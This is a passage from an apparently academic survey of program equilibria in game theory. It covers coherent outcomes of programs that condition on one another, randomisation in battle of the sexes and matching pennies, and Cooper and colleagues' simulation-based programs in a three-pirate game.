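Programs that condition on future actions can create circular dependence. Suppose the game lasts two rounds. Player 1 cooperates until player 2 has defected. Player 2 defects in both rounds if player 1 ever defects, and otherwise cooperates. Cooperation throughout is coherent, but so is an outcome in which player 2 defects in both rounds and player 1 defects only in the second. In that outcome, player 1 defects in round 2 because player 2 defected in round 1, and player 2 defects in round 1 because player 1 will defect in round 2. Player 1's total payoff is then 1 and player 2's is 5, instead of 6 each.

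Programs that depend on each other can still have only one coherent outcome. If both players submit programs that cooperate when "the opponent cooperates or defects," the condition is always true, so CC is the only coherent outcome. The programs still depend on each other because the condition mentions the opponent. Replacing it with the constant "true" removes this circular dependence. The test for uniqueness therefore depends on how the players word their conditions, even though the coherent outcomes don't.

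With more players, there are quickly too many outcomes to check one by one. Suppose that of five voters, three vote yes if and only if a majority does, and two vote yes if and only if everybody does. Of the 32 possible outcomes, three are coherent: all vote yes, all vote no, or only the three majority voters vote yes. With thirty voters, there would be more than a billion outcomes to check.

Checking whether a given outcome is coherent takes little time, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove the NP-completeness by translating a known hard problem into this one. The known problem is deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

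1. For each variable, they add a player whose condition justifies either action. Together, these players' actions stand for one choice of true and false.
2. They add one more player, who defects if and only if that player cooperates and the formula is false.
3. The last player can't coherently defect, because that would require the player to cooperate. The last player can coherently cooperate only if the formula is true.

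The coherent outcomes therefore correspond one to one to the choices that make the formula true, so counting the outcomes is as hard as counting those choices. Banning programs from conditioning on their own player's action wouldn't make the problem easier, because two players who match each other can replace each variable's player, and two who contradict each other unless the formula is true can replace the last player.

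### Choosing among several coherent outcomes

An equilibrium analysis needs a payoff for every pair of programs, but coherence provides one only where exactly one outcome is coherent. Barasz and colleagues object that the approach therefore doesn't amount to an algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues compare the situation to Nash equilibrium, which is useful even though a game may have several equilibria or, without randomisation, none. The comparison is weak because a game with several Nash equilibria still has a payoff in every cell of its table, and those payoffs are needed to find the equilibria. Here the cell for two copies of Match has no payoff until someone adds a rule that picks an outcome.

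That rule determines whether two copies of Match are in equilibrium. If it selects the best coherent outcome, both players cooperate and get 3. Only CC and DD are coherent with Match, so a player who switches to another program gets 3, 1 or whatever payoff the rules assign when no outcome is coherent. If that last payoff is at most 3, neither player gains by switching.

If the rule picks the worst coherent outcome, two copies of Match get 1 each. A player who switches to CooperateBot gets 3, because CC is then the only coherent outcome. More generally, if the rule picks CC with probability p and DD otherwise, each player expects 1 + 2p. Switching still gives 3, so the pair is in equilibrium only if p is 1.

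| Rule when several outcomes are coherent | Payoff to each of two Matches | Payoff after switching to CooperateBot | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one counts | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| The worst one counts | 1 | 3 | No |
| Each is equally likely | 2 | 3 | No |
| Everyone gets 0 | 0 | 3 | No |

Under the worst-outcome rule, a pair of DefectBots is the only equilibrium among the four conditions that depend only on the opponent's action. Allowing self-reference restores cooperation. If both players submit the implication condition, CC is the only outcome that satisfies both conditions, so each player gets 3 under any rule in the table. If one player switches to another condition, the result is either CC or no coherent outcome.

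The best outcome isn't always well defined. Two copies of Mismatch can coherently play CD or DC, and the players disagree about which is better. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) accept a coherent outcome only if every player likes it at least as much as every other coherent outcome. They consider base games with non-negative payoffs and give all players 0 if no outcome qualifies. Two copies of Match then get 3 each, and two copies of Mismatch get 0. When players can randomise, Bastianello and Ismail use the stricter rule in the last row of the table, which accepts only a unique solution.

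The rule for choosing among coherent outcomes has to be part of the game. If each program calculated the coherent outcomes and picked one itself, a Match that picked the best would cooperate while a Match that picked the worst would defect. The first player would get 0 and the second 4, and the outcome wouldn't be coherent for either program.

Coherence leaves this choice open because it allows circular reasons. When two copies of Match cooperate, each does so only because the other does. Van der Hoek and colleagues compare their definition with answer sets, a standard way to interpret a collection of if-then rules in logic programming. Answer sets don't allow circular reasons, so they leave the actions of two copies of Match undecided. The two approaches agree only after one adds a rule that each player takes exactly one action. For two FairBots, Löb's theorem settles the choice without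 an outside rule.

### Pairs with no coherent outcome

Match against Mismatch needs a default payoff, just as programs that never halt do. Bastianello and Ismail first set it to 0 for everyone. They also consider using the average over all outcomes in which at least one player follows their own condition. Each of the four outcomes satisfies either Match or Mismatch, so the average would include all four and give both players 2.

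In Bastianello and Ismail's model, a default of 0 does little harm when there are two players. Each player's conditions can depend only on the other player's action, so a player can always switch to an unconditional action, and the opponent's condition then determines the opponent's action. They prove that the equilibrium outcomes are those that give each player at least the payoff that player can guarantee with a single action. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma these are CC and DD, and their construction for CC uses two copies of Match.

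With more players, the others can respond to a deviation by contradicting one another. For example, if player 1 deviates, player 2 can match player 3 while player 3 mismatches player 2, so no outcome is coherent, whatever player 1 does. Bastianello and Ismail state that with four or more players, every outcome of the base game becomes an equilibrium outcome in this way, including those that give a player less than they could guarantee in that game.

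A single opponent can make the same threat with a self-referential program. Suppose player 1 submits CooperateBot, and player 2 submits "I cooperate if and only if we both defect". The only coherent outcome is that player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, so player 1 gets 0 and player 2 gets 4. If player 1 switches to DefectBot, no outcome is coherent. If the default payoff is 0, player 1 gains nothing by switching, and the original pair of programs is an equilibrium. If the default is mutual defection, player 1 gets 1 by switching, so the original pair is not an equilibrium.

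*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two retailers who each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. One can also avoid this circularity by arranging conditions in levels, each defined in terms of the levels below it, as Nigel Howard (not the Howard of the BASIC program) proposed in 1971. Kalai and colleagues suspect that his model found few applications because it was complex.

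Their own solution is to let a commitment depend on the opponent's commitment instead of the resulting action. If two retailers each post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450. The newspaper can reject any advertisement that doesn't specify a price for each advertisement the competitor might post, so every pair of permitted advertisements leads to definite prices. But such a promise again depends on what the opponent wrote. A retailer who posts $500 with this promise sells at $400 against a competitor who posts $450 with no promise, and at $450 against one who posts $500 with the same promise, even though both competitors sell at $450.

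## Matching pennies and battle of the sexes: where the randomness enters

Most of the programs discussed so far choose definite actions, but some games call for chance. Two people who prefer different venues can share the advantage by tossing a coin, and a player whose opponent wins by guessing correctly has to be hard to predict. In a program game, random numbers can enter in three places:

- The player draws at random which program to submit. The opponent's program then reads the text that came out of the draw.
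- The program draws random numbers privately while it runs. The opponent's program can read the instruction to draw but not the result.
- All programs read one shared random sequence while they run.

Tennenholtz uses only private random draws, while *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* allows draws only before players submit their programs. Cooper and colleagues use private draws, with or without a shared random sequence.

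### Battle of the sexes with independent draws

Two people want to meet at venue A or venue B. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B.

| | Player 2 goes to A | Player 2 goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes to B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose player 1 goes to A with probability p and player 2 independently goes to A with probability q. Their expected payoffs are

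u₁ = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) and u₂ = pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q).

The difference u₁ − u₂ is p + q − 1, so the payoffs are equal only when q = 1 − p. Each player then gets 3p(1 − p), which has a maximum of 3/4 at p = 1/2. At that point each player flips a separate fair coin, so they choose different venues half the time.

If both players follow the same fair coin flip, they always meet and each gets 3/2 on average. No equal split can be better, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 3.

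Programs with private draws can reach 3/4 each in equilibrium. Both players submit a program that tosses a fair coin against its own copy and punishes any other text. To punish player 1, player 2 goes to A with probability q. Player 1 then gets 2q at A and 1 − q at B. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/3, where player 1 gets 2/3. The same calculation gives 2/3 for player 2. Since 3/4 exceeds 2/3, neither player gains by submitting a different program.

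In battle of the sexes without programs, the only equilibrium in which both players randomise gives each an expected payoff of 2/3. Flipping fair coins isn't an equilibrium, because either player could raise their expected payoff to 1 by always going to their preferred venue. In the program game, that switch changes the text of the player's program and triggers the punishment.

### A lottery that neither player can bias

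Tennenholtz's theorem covers only independent draws, and he left mixtures of programs for further study. Kalai and colleagues showed that two players can create a shared coin flip by making random draws before they submit their programs, and Fortnow adapted their technique to Turing machines.

1. The players settle on one program with a blank for a string of n bits, and on a table that assigns a pair of actions to every n-bit string. For an equal split in battle of the sexes, n is 1. The string 0 sends both players to A, and 1 sends both to B.
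2. Each player tosses n fair coins, writes the results into the blank and submits the program.
3. Each program checks that the opponent's text is the expected one, ignoring the string. If it isn't, the program punishes the opponent.
4. If the texts agree, each program combines the two strings bit by bit. It writes 0 where the bits are the same and 1 where they differ.
5. Each program looks up the combined string in the table and plays its own player's action.

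Both programs read the same two strings, so they find the same entry in the table and the players always meet.

Suppose player 2 always writes 1, hoping to end up at B. If player 1's bit is 0, the combined bit is 1 and they go to B. If player 1's bit is 1, the combined bit is 0 and they go to A. Player 1's bit is fair, so the chance of B is still 1/2. The same argument works for strings of length n. Whatever string player 2 writes, exactly one of player 1's strings produces each combined string, so each combined string has probability 2⁻ⁿ. The lottery is therefore fair if either player tosses fairly, whatever the other does.

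Player 2 could instead submit a program that reads player 1's string and goes to B regardless, but its text would fail the check in step 3.

Fortnow's payoffs shrink with running time, so a player would also prefer any string that made the program finish sooner. His programs take the same time whatever the string is, which removes this reason to choose one string over another.

The players must also submit at the same time. If player 2 saw player 1's string first, player 2 could pick the string that leads to B. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract for a similar game in which each player encloses the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. The contract favours one player if the numbers match and the other if they don't. A cryptographic alternative to the envelopes is for each player to openly submit a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice nobody else can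 tell which, but the player who built the number can prove it later by revealing the factors.

Longer strings allow unequal splits. With two bits, the table can send both players to B for the string 11 and to A for the other three strings. Player 1 then expects 7/4 and player 2 expects 5/4. With n bits, every probability is a multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, so no number of bits can send the players to A with probability exactly 2/3. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by having each player draw a number between 0 and 1. Their programs, which they call devices, add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. They also give a finite version. For thirds, each player draws 0, 1 or 2, and the devices take the remainder when the sum is divided by 3. If one remainder means B and the other two mean A, the expected payoffs are exactly 5/3 and 4/3.

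The lottery can also replace a shared source of randomness that programs read while running. Cooper and colleagues suggest that players write random strings into their programs, which use them as seeds to generate one long pseudorandom sequence. A finite seed can only approximate an endless random sequence, and they leave open how well this works for programs that simulate each other.

Fortnow remarks that the same technique would give Tennenholtz's model correlated payoffs if players could draw their programs at random. The loop-free language would first need an instruction for reading part of a text, because a program that can only compare whole files can't tell whether another file differs only in its random string or is a different program.

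### Matching pennies with private draws

In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ, and player 2 gets the reverse. Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, which is both the most player 1 can guarantee and the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1.

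A program that tosses its own coin while it runs keeps this guarantee. The opponent's program can read every line of it and still match the result only half the time, so no opponent can hold a player below 1/2. Since the payoffs always add up to 1, every program equilibrium gives both players exactly 1/2, as in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the ability to read code changes the equilibrium payoffs a great deal.

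### Matching pennies with deterministic programs

Now suppose that programs can't toss coins. Player 2 can still toss one beforehand and, depending on the result, submit a program that always plays heads or one that always plays tails. But the result is no longer secret when the programs run, because player 1's program reads player 2's. It then plays the same side, so player 2 gets 0.

A more complicated program doesn't help player 2, because player 1's program can simulate it, as Fortnow's punishing program does, and match the result. If player 2's program could toss a coin, the simulation would be right only half the time, and player 2 would get 1/2 again.

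The punishment level is therefore 0 for both players, and very unequal outcomes become equilibria. The players can split the payoffs about 0.9 to 0.1 by using the joint lottery with ten bits. The table assigns matching choices to 922 of the 1,024 strings and different choices to the other 102. Player 1's expected payoff is 0.9004 and player 2's is 0.0996, both slightly reduced by the discount for running time. Player 2 could guarantee 1/2 in the base game, but in the program game player 2 gets 0 by submitting any other text. Swapping the roles gives player 2 the larger share.

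This result also depends on the payoff rule for programs that never halt. Player 2 might submit a program that runs player 1's program and plays the opposite side. The two programs would then run each other forever, and under Fortnow's rules both players would get 0, so player 2 gains nothing. If a program that never halts counted as playing heads, player 1 would win every time by submitting CopyBot, which would always count as playing the same side as its opponent.

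In the model of Duclaux and colleagues, where players may draw from a finite set of deterministic programs, the players' shares depend on the set. If it contains only HeadsBot and TailsBot, which always play heads and tails, the players are in the base game and get 1/2 each. The designer could add one more program in either of two ways:

- Echo plays the same side as HeadsBot or TailsBot, and heads against its own copy. Player 1 wins every time by submitting it.
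- Contrary plays the opposite side to HeadsBot or TailsBot, and heads against its own copy. The choices now match exactly when both players submit the same program. In equilibrium each player picks one of the three at random, so player 1 gets 1/3 and player 2 gets 2/3.

Both programs recognise the constant programs by their text, so they halt against every program in their sets. Matching pennies is worth 1/2, 1 or 1/3 to player 1, depending on which programs the designer allows.

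### Keeping an early draw secret

Players who draw their actions at random before submitting can keep their guarantee if the rules stop programs from using the result, as in the model of Kalai and colleagues. Each player submits a random number, a fallback action and a code for a lottery. If the codes agree, the lottery decides what both players do. If they differ, each player's fallback action takes effect, and neither device can make its action depend on the other player's. A player can also use the fallback to decline to commit. Because neither device can use the other player's draw, a punisher and a deviator can both safely choose their fallback actions at random. The punishment levels are therefore the same as in Tennenholtz's model, although the devices do not randomize.

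They illustrate the need for this rule with a game between a trend setter, who wants the two styles to differ, and a copier, who wants them to match. Either player can also give up the prize.

| | Copier wears A | Copier wears B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend setter wears A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter wears B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

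With private draws only, suppose each player fights for the prize with probability p and picks a style by a fair coin. When both fight, each expects 2. Each player's overall expected payoff is then

2p² + 10p(1 − p) = 10p − 8p²,

which is at most 3⅛, at p = 5/8. A joint lottery that lets one player fight while the other relinquishes gives 5 each.

The punishment level is 2 if neither style is visible in advance, but 1 if the punisher's program can read the deviator's style. A lottery that gives the trend setter the prize 15 per cent of the time has expected payoffs of 1.5 and 8.5. It is an equilibrium for Fortnow's programs, which can punish down to 1, but not for the devices of Kalai and colleagues, which can punish only down to 2. Visibility can also help the deviator, whose program can read a fixed style named in the punisher's text and get 3. Fortnow's punishing program avoids this by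 choosing its action only after it has found the deviator's.

Kalai and colleagues see advantages in both timings. Private draws make it easy to punish unpredictably, while players who draw early, in their own minds, don't need a device that can randomise. Kalai and colleagues consider the early draw necessary for the full range of correlated payoffs, which is right when the players have no shared source of randomness.

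### Comparing the arrangements

The following table gives each arrangement's best equal split in battle of the sexes and its punishment levels in both games. Where programs are deterministic, a player whose program never halts is assumed to get 0.

| Where randomness enters | Feasible payoffs | Best equal split, battle of the sexes | Punishment level, battle of the sexes | Punishment level, matching pennies |
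|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Single cells of the payoff table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Private draws | Without correlation | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Draws before submission | With correlation | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Draws before submission, with protected fallback actions | With correlation | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Draws before submission and private draws | With correlation | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Shared sequence | With correlation | 3/2 | 0 | 0 |
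| Shared sequence and private draws | With correlation | 3/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Without randomness, any two submitted programs lead to a single cell, and in battle of the sexes the players get equal payoffs only in cells where they go to different venues. The punisher's program can simulate a deviator's program to find out which venue it chooses, then go to the other one. The deviator gets 0, as in matching pennies.

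Draws before submission add the joint lottery and every payoff that is feasible with correlation. They don't change the punishment, because everything after submission is deterministic. In battle of the sexes, players can therefore get 3/2 each, but they can also get stuck in an equilibrium where they almost never meet and get 0.1 each. Protecting the fallback action raises the punishment level to 2/3, since the deviator can choose a venue at random without the punisher's program reacting to it. Private draws have the same effect. A player who goes to the preferred venue one time in three expects 2/3 wherever the opponent goes.

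In battle of the sexes, programs that share a random sequence can read the same bit and go to the venue it indicates, so they need no lottery. But if the programs have no other source of randomness, a punisher can run the deviator's program on the same sequence, predict its move, and hold the deviator to a payoff of 0. Adding private sequences, as Cooper and colleagues do, restores the punishment levels of 2/3 in battle of the sexes and 1/2 in matching pennies.

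### Random sources that only some players share

With more than two players, the punishment level also depends on which random sources the punishers share. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) study teams whose members share random numbers, which they call dice. In their main example, three team members and an opponent called the Devil each choose heads or tails. The team wins if all four choices match. The Devil knows the team's strategy but sees none of the dice.

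The team wins if all three members match the Devil. This happens with probability 1/8 if they toss separate coins, 1/4 if two of them share a coin and so make the same choice, and 1/2 if all three share one.

The hard case is when each pair shares a die that the third member can't see. Brice and colleagues prove that the team can win with probability about 0.278. Each die shows a random number between 0 and 1. Team members say heads if both numbers they see are above 0.347, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if every die is above 0.347, which has probability 0.653³, or about 0.278. All three say tails if at least two dice are below it, which is equally likely. If exactly one die is below it, the member who can't see that die says heads while the others say tails, and the team loses.

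If the Devil is a deviator in a program game and the team members are the punishers, the punishment level is the Devil's chance of winning. It is 7/8 when the punishers draw independently, as Tennenholtz assumes, and 1/2 when they share one hidden source. A source that the Devil can also read doesn't help because, as Brice and colleagues show, the team would do at least as well by always using its most favourable outcome. For the same reason, random strings in the submitted texts can't help punishers surprise a deviator whose program reads them.

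Brice and colleagues point to related work in distributed computing, where too much shared randomness can leak secrets or open unintended channels of communication. They also point to work by economists on firms that face legal or organisational limits on randomising together, and to voting research on how signals that only some voters see affect the result.

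## The three pirates: simulation with and without shared randomness

Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot uses random numbers to avoid the endless chain of simulations that two CopyBots start. It cooperates with probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the resulting action.

If both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, the chain contains at least n runs with probability 0.9ⁿ, so it ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate and get 3 each. The average number of runs is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 here and 99 when ε is 0.01.

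Filan considers this wasteful because, when ε is small, the programs simulate each other for a long time and achieve nothing. Oesterheld replies in the same interview that a program could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random instead of running the simulations.

Always defecting against this program doesn't pay if ε is at most 2/3, and neither does defecting some of the time. If a player switches to a program that cooperates with probability x, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, and the player who switched expects

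1 − x + 3(ε + (1 − ε)x) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with x, so the player does best by always cooperating and gets 3. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lets the players choose different values of ε. Both must be at most 2/3, and one may be 0, so CopyBot and an ε-grounded FairBot are also in equilibrium.

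### The match as the last round of a repeated game

The chain of runs resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each round is the last with probability ε. The program at the end of the chain plays the first round and cooperates, as tit for tat does. Every other program copies its opponent's action from the round before. The submitted programs play the last round, and only that round determines the payoffs.

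The payoffs match too. In the repeated game, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the expected total is 3 + 1/ε. Multiplying by ε gives 1 + 3ε, which is what DefectBot earns against the ε-grounded FairBot.

Oesterheld's construction turns any strategy for a two-player repeated game into a program, as long as the strategy responds only to the opponent's last action. The program inherits the strategy's weaknesses. Tit for tat loses slightly to a constant defector because it cooperates in the first round, and the ε-grounded FairBot likewise loses to DefectBot by 4ε, scoring 1 − ε to DefectBot's 1 + 3ε. Filan points out that the construction excludes some well-known strategies. Win-stay, lose-switch needs to know both players' last actions, because it repeats its own last action if the opponent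 cooperated and changes it otherwise.

Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn 4. Oesterheld describes an opponent against whom this cooperation is right. The opponent draws a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot. Each later program cooperates only if the other player's program cooperates with the one before it. The opponent picks CooperateBot with probability ε, and each later program with 1 − ε times the probability of the one before. Defecting against any one program gains 1, but loses 3 whenever the opponent picks the next program instead. Defecting is worthwhile only if 3(1 − ε) is less than 1, so the limit on ε is again 2/3.

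### Why three players are harder

With three players, the obvious extension is to run both opponents' programs whenever the program doesn't cooperate at once. Each run can then start two more. Let h be the probability that a program halts. Either it cooperates at once or both of its runs have to halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the probability of halting is at most ε/(1 − ε), the smaller solution of this equation. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 1/9.

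A program could instead run only one opponent's program, chosen at random, which is enough in some games. In one three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each cooperator gives every player 1, and each defector keeps 2. A player who defects with probability q gains q before the others respond. Each of the others then defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because that player's program may run the defector's program or the third player's, which may in turn have run the defector's. The defector loses 1 each time one of them defects, so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/3.

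This works because defecting punishes everyone at once, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 chooses between doing nothing, taking 3 from player 2 and giving it to player 3, and doing the reverse. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing.

A defector gains 5, loses 3 if the other player defects in return, and loses another 3 if the referee makes a transfer. Even if the other player always retaliates, the referee must make the transfer with probability at least 2/3 to deter defection. This holds whether player 2 or player 3 defects, so a referee's program that simulates only one of them can't deter both. It also can't tell who defected first. If player 2's program defects in the simulation, it may be retaliating against player 3 in a simulation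 further down the chain, and a transfer from player 2 would then reward player 3.

### Giving every run an earlier round

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by making each program work out its round before it runs anything. Every program receives the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and follows these steps:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are T of them, the program plays round T + 1.
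2. If it is in round 1, it plays its strategy's opening action.
3. If it is in a later round, it reconstructs each earlier round by running all the players' programs, including its own, on the same sequence with some numbers removed from the front.
4. It plays the action that its strategy selects after this history.

For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the sequence begin 0.52, 0.31, 0.07, 0.84. Two numbers come before 0.07, so every program is in round 3. To reconstruct round 1, a program runs all the programs on the sequence that starts at 0.07, and they play their opening actions immediately. To reconstruct round 2, it runs them on the sequence that starts at 0.31, and they reconstruct round 1 themselves.

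A program that receives the sequence starting at 0.31 in a simulation has the same input as in a real match with that sequence, so it can't cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match. Since it has the whole history, it can also look back more than one round and identify who defected first.

The programs halt with probability 1 because each run takes place in an earlier round than the program that started it, and programs in round 1 run nothing. This also holds if the players choose different values of ε, all above 0. If one player submits a different kind of program, the others still halt against it provided that, among other conditions, it starts finitely many runs, never runs itself, and removes at most a fixed number c of terms from the front of the sequence. They halt because the sequence eventually contains c + 1 numbers in a row below ε, and the chain of runs can't skip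 all of them.

A program that halts with probability 1 can still take too long to run. With three players, a program in round T + 1 starts 4ᵀ − 1 runs, counting the runs inside other runs. That is 262,143 runs in round 10, which is the average round when ε is 0.1. Each further round multiplies the number of runs by four but is only 10 per cent less likely, so the expected running time is infinite. But most of these runs are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse the result of each run, they need only three runs for each earlier round, or 27 in round 10. The expected running time is then finite, as long as the strategies themselves are quick to compute.

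### The pirates with a shared sequence

Cooper and colleagues test the method on a game in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with the gold, or hire a lawyer to enforce a fair split.

| What the pirates do | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 10 each |
| One hires a lawyer, two cooperate | 9 for the one with the lawyer, 10 each for the others |
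| One or two defect, and at most one hires a lawyer | 14 for each defector, 0 for the others |
| All three defect | 14 each for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |
| Two or three hire a lawyer | 9 each |

A single lawyer can't stop a defector, but two lawyers hold the third pirate to 9 whatever that pirate does.

With a shared sequence, three programs can sustain a payoff of 10 each if they cooperate as long as everyone has cooperated in every earlier round, and hire a lawyer otherwise. Suppose one pirate submits a program that first defects in some round. If the match reaches that round, it is the real one with probability ε, and the pirate gets 14, a gain of 4. With probability 1 − ε, the real round comes later, when the other two programs have reconstructed the defection and both hire lawyers. The pirate then gets at most 9, a loss of at least 1. The expected gain is therefore at most 4ε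 − (1 − ε), which isn't positive if ε is at most 1/5.

A pirate could try to avoid this by defecting according to a private random number. Each program has a private random sequence as well as the shared one. If the other programs simulated its private draws with their own numbers, they would reconstruct different histories. Cooper and colleagues therefore replace the action of any simulated program that reads its private sequence with a special symbol. The other pirates' programs treat this symbol like a defection and hire lawyers. All the programs then agree on the history, and a program can still use its private numbers to punish unpredictably.

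The same method gives a folk theorem. With a shared sequence, any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than the punishment level arise in some program equilibrium, if ε is small enough. The programs follow a fixed schedule of outcomes that averages to the target payoffs, and they punish the first player to deviate from it. As with two players, each player's expected payoff is ε times their expected total in the repeated game.

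### The pirates without a shared sequence

Now suppose each program receives only its own random sequence. Each program works out its round from that sequence and runs the other programs on shortened versions of it. The programs still halt, but one may be in round 3 while another is in round 12, and they reconstruct different histories.

Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that defects if the number immediately after the first one below ε is below 3/4, and cooperates otherwise. The other pirates' programs never remove this number when they shorten their sequences, so pirate 1's program defects either in every run that pirate 2's program starts or in none of them. Pirate 2's program detects a defection with probability 3/4, or slightly less because it runs nothing in round 1. The same is true of pirate 3's program. Pirate 1's program defects in the real match with probability 3/4. These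 three events are independent because they depend on three different sequences.

The other pirates have two useful ways to respond when their programs detect a defection:

- **They hire lawyers.** Both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise there is at most one lawyer, and pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, which averages 13. The expected payoff is 9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.
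- **They defect.** Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting whatever they do, which contributes 10.5. Pirate 1 also gets 10 in the one match in 64 where all three cooperate. The expected payoff is about 10.66.

Combining the two responses doesn't help either, so pirate 1 gets more than 10 and mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

If pirate 1 defects with probability q, lawyers deter this only when q is above about 0.88, because otherwise the two lawyers coincide too rarely. Defecting in return hurts a pirate who usually cooperates but can't harm one who is defecting at the same time, so it works only when q is below about 0.69. Between these values, pirate 1 profits even if the others know q in advance. With a shared sequence, this strategy fails because the defection and both responses depend on the same number, so two lawyers are there whenever pirate 1 defects after round 1.

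Cooper and colleagues show that, apart from borderline cases, players who randomise independently can sustain their strategies if and only if none of them gains from deviating with some probability when each other player independently detects the deviation with that same probability.

### Payoffs that add up

Independent detection does no harm if payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Expected payoffs then depend only on the probability of each action, not on whether two punishments happen together. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem without shared randomness, covering all payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player more than the punishment level.

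The standard Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. The game with the referee is another. A player who defects with probability q in that game gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so defecting brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/6. In the pirate game, by contrast, the effect of one lawyer depends on whether there is another.

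Having the whole history also helps with two players. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 either returns $4 and keeps $2, or returns $2 and keeps $4. The players can sustain an equilibrium in which player 1 always sends the money and player 2 returns $4 about half the time. Player 2's program returns $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even ones, and player 1's program keeps the money if player 2's program returned $2 in any earlier odd round. Oesterheld's original program receives one action without the round number, so it can't distinguish a scheduled $2 from cheating.

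The new programs fail in a harsher version, where a greedy player 2 returns nothing and keeps all $6. If player 2 is greedy with a small probability q, they gain about 4q but lose only 2q from player 1 detecting the greed and keeping the money. A different program for player 1 can still sustain the fair outcome, in which player 2 submits a program that always returns $4. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. If player 2 is instead greedy with probability q, their expected payoff is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2. With a single run, it would be (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which reaches 2.25 at q = 1/4.

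### What no simulation can sustain

Since other simulation methods can do better in some games, Cooper and colleagues ask whether any of them would work for the pirates. They define a simulationist program as one that uses the other players' programs only by running them, and only on each other or on further simulationist programs. The last restriction prevents a program from learning about another program's text indirectly. Without it, a program could run an ε-grounded FairBot against a program that cooperates only with certain texts. The FairBot would usually copy that program's answer, which would reveal something about the FairBot's own text.

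They also require that the programs still halt if one of them changes only its output, which rules out looping as a threat. The ε-grounded programs meet this condition because which runs they start doesn't depend on the actions those runs return.

Under these conditions, mutual cooperation between the pirates isn't an equilibrium without shared randomness. The proof assigns every simulationist program a round according to how deep its chain of runs goes. If a player's program deviates only from round n onwards, another program can detect this only if it is itself in round n + 1 or later. The rounds are independent, because each program has its own random numbers. The argument for the pirates then runs as follows:

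1. Let n be the latest round that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects from round n onwards.
2. If the others respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. They therefore have to hire lawyers.
3. Suppose pirate 3 always hires one. If pirate 1 defects with probability a and pirate 2 hires a lawyer with probability b, pirate 1's expected gain is 4a(1 − b) − b. Since a is at least 3/4, b must also be at least 3/4 to prevent a gain. Pirate 2's program must therefore reach round n + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
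4. The same argument applies if pirate 2 defects from round n + 1 onwards, so pirate 1's program must reach round n + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of n.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem includes this outcome, since 10 each is feasible and above the punishment level. The pirates can sustain it by all submitting the same program, which cooperates if all three texts match and hires a lawyer otherwise. A pirate who submits any other text then faces two lawyers for certain. Programs that simulate each other don't need matching texts, but without shared randomness they can't guarantee that two punishers act together.

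The players could still create a shared sequence by a joint lottery over random seeds. But a finite seed allows only finitely many rounds, and a program that recognised the last round could defect safely, since no simulation could come after it. Cooper and colleagues expect that long seeds would make this impractical to exploit and the possible gain very small, but they haven't worked this out.

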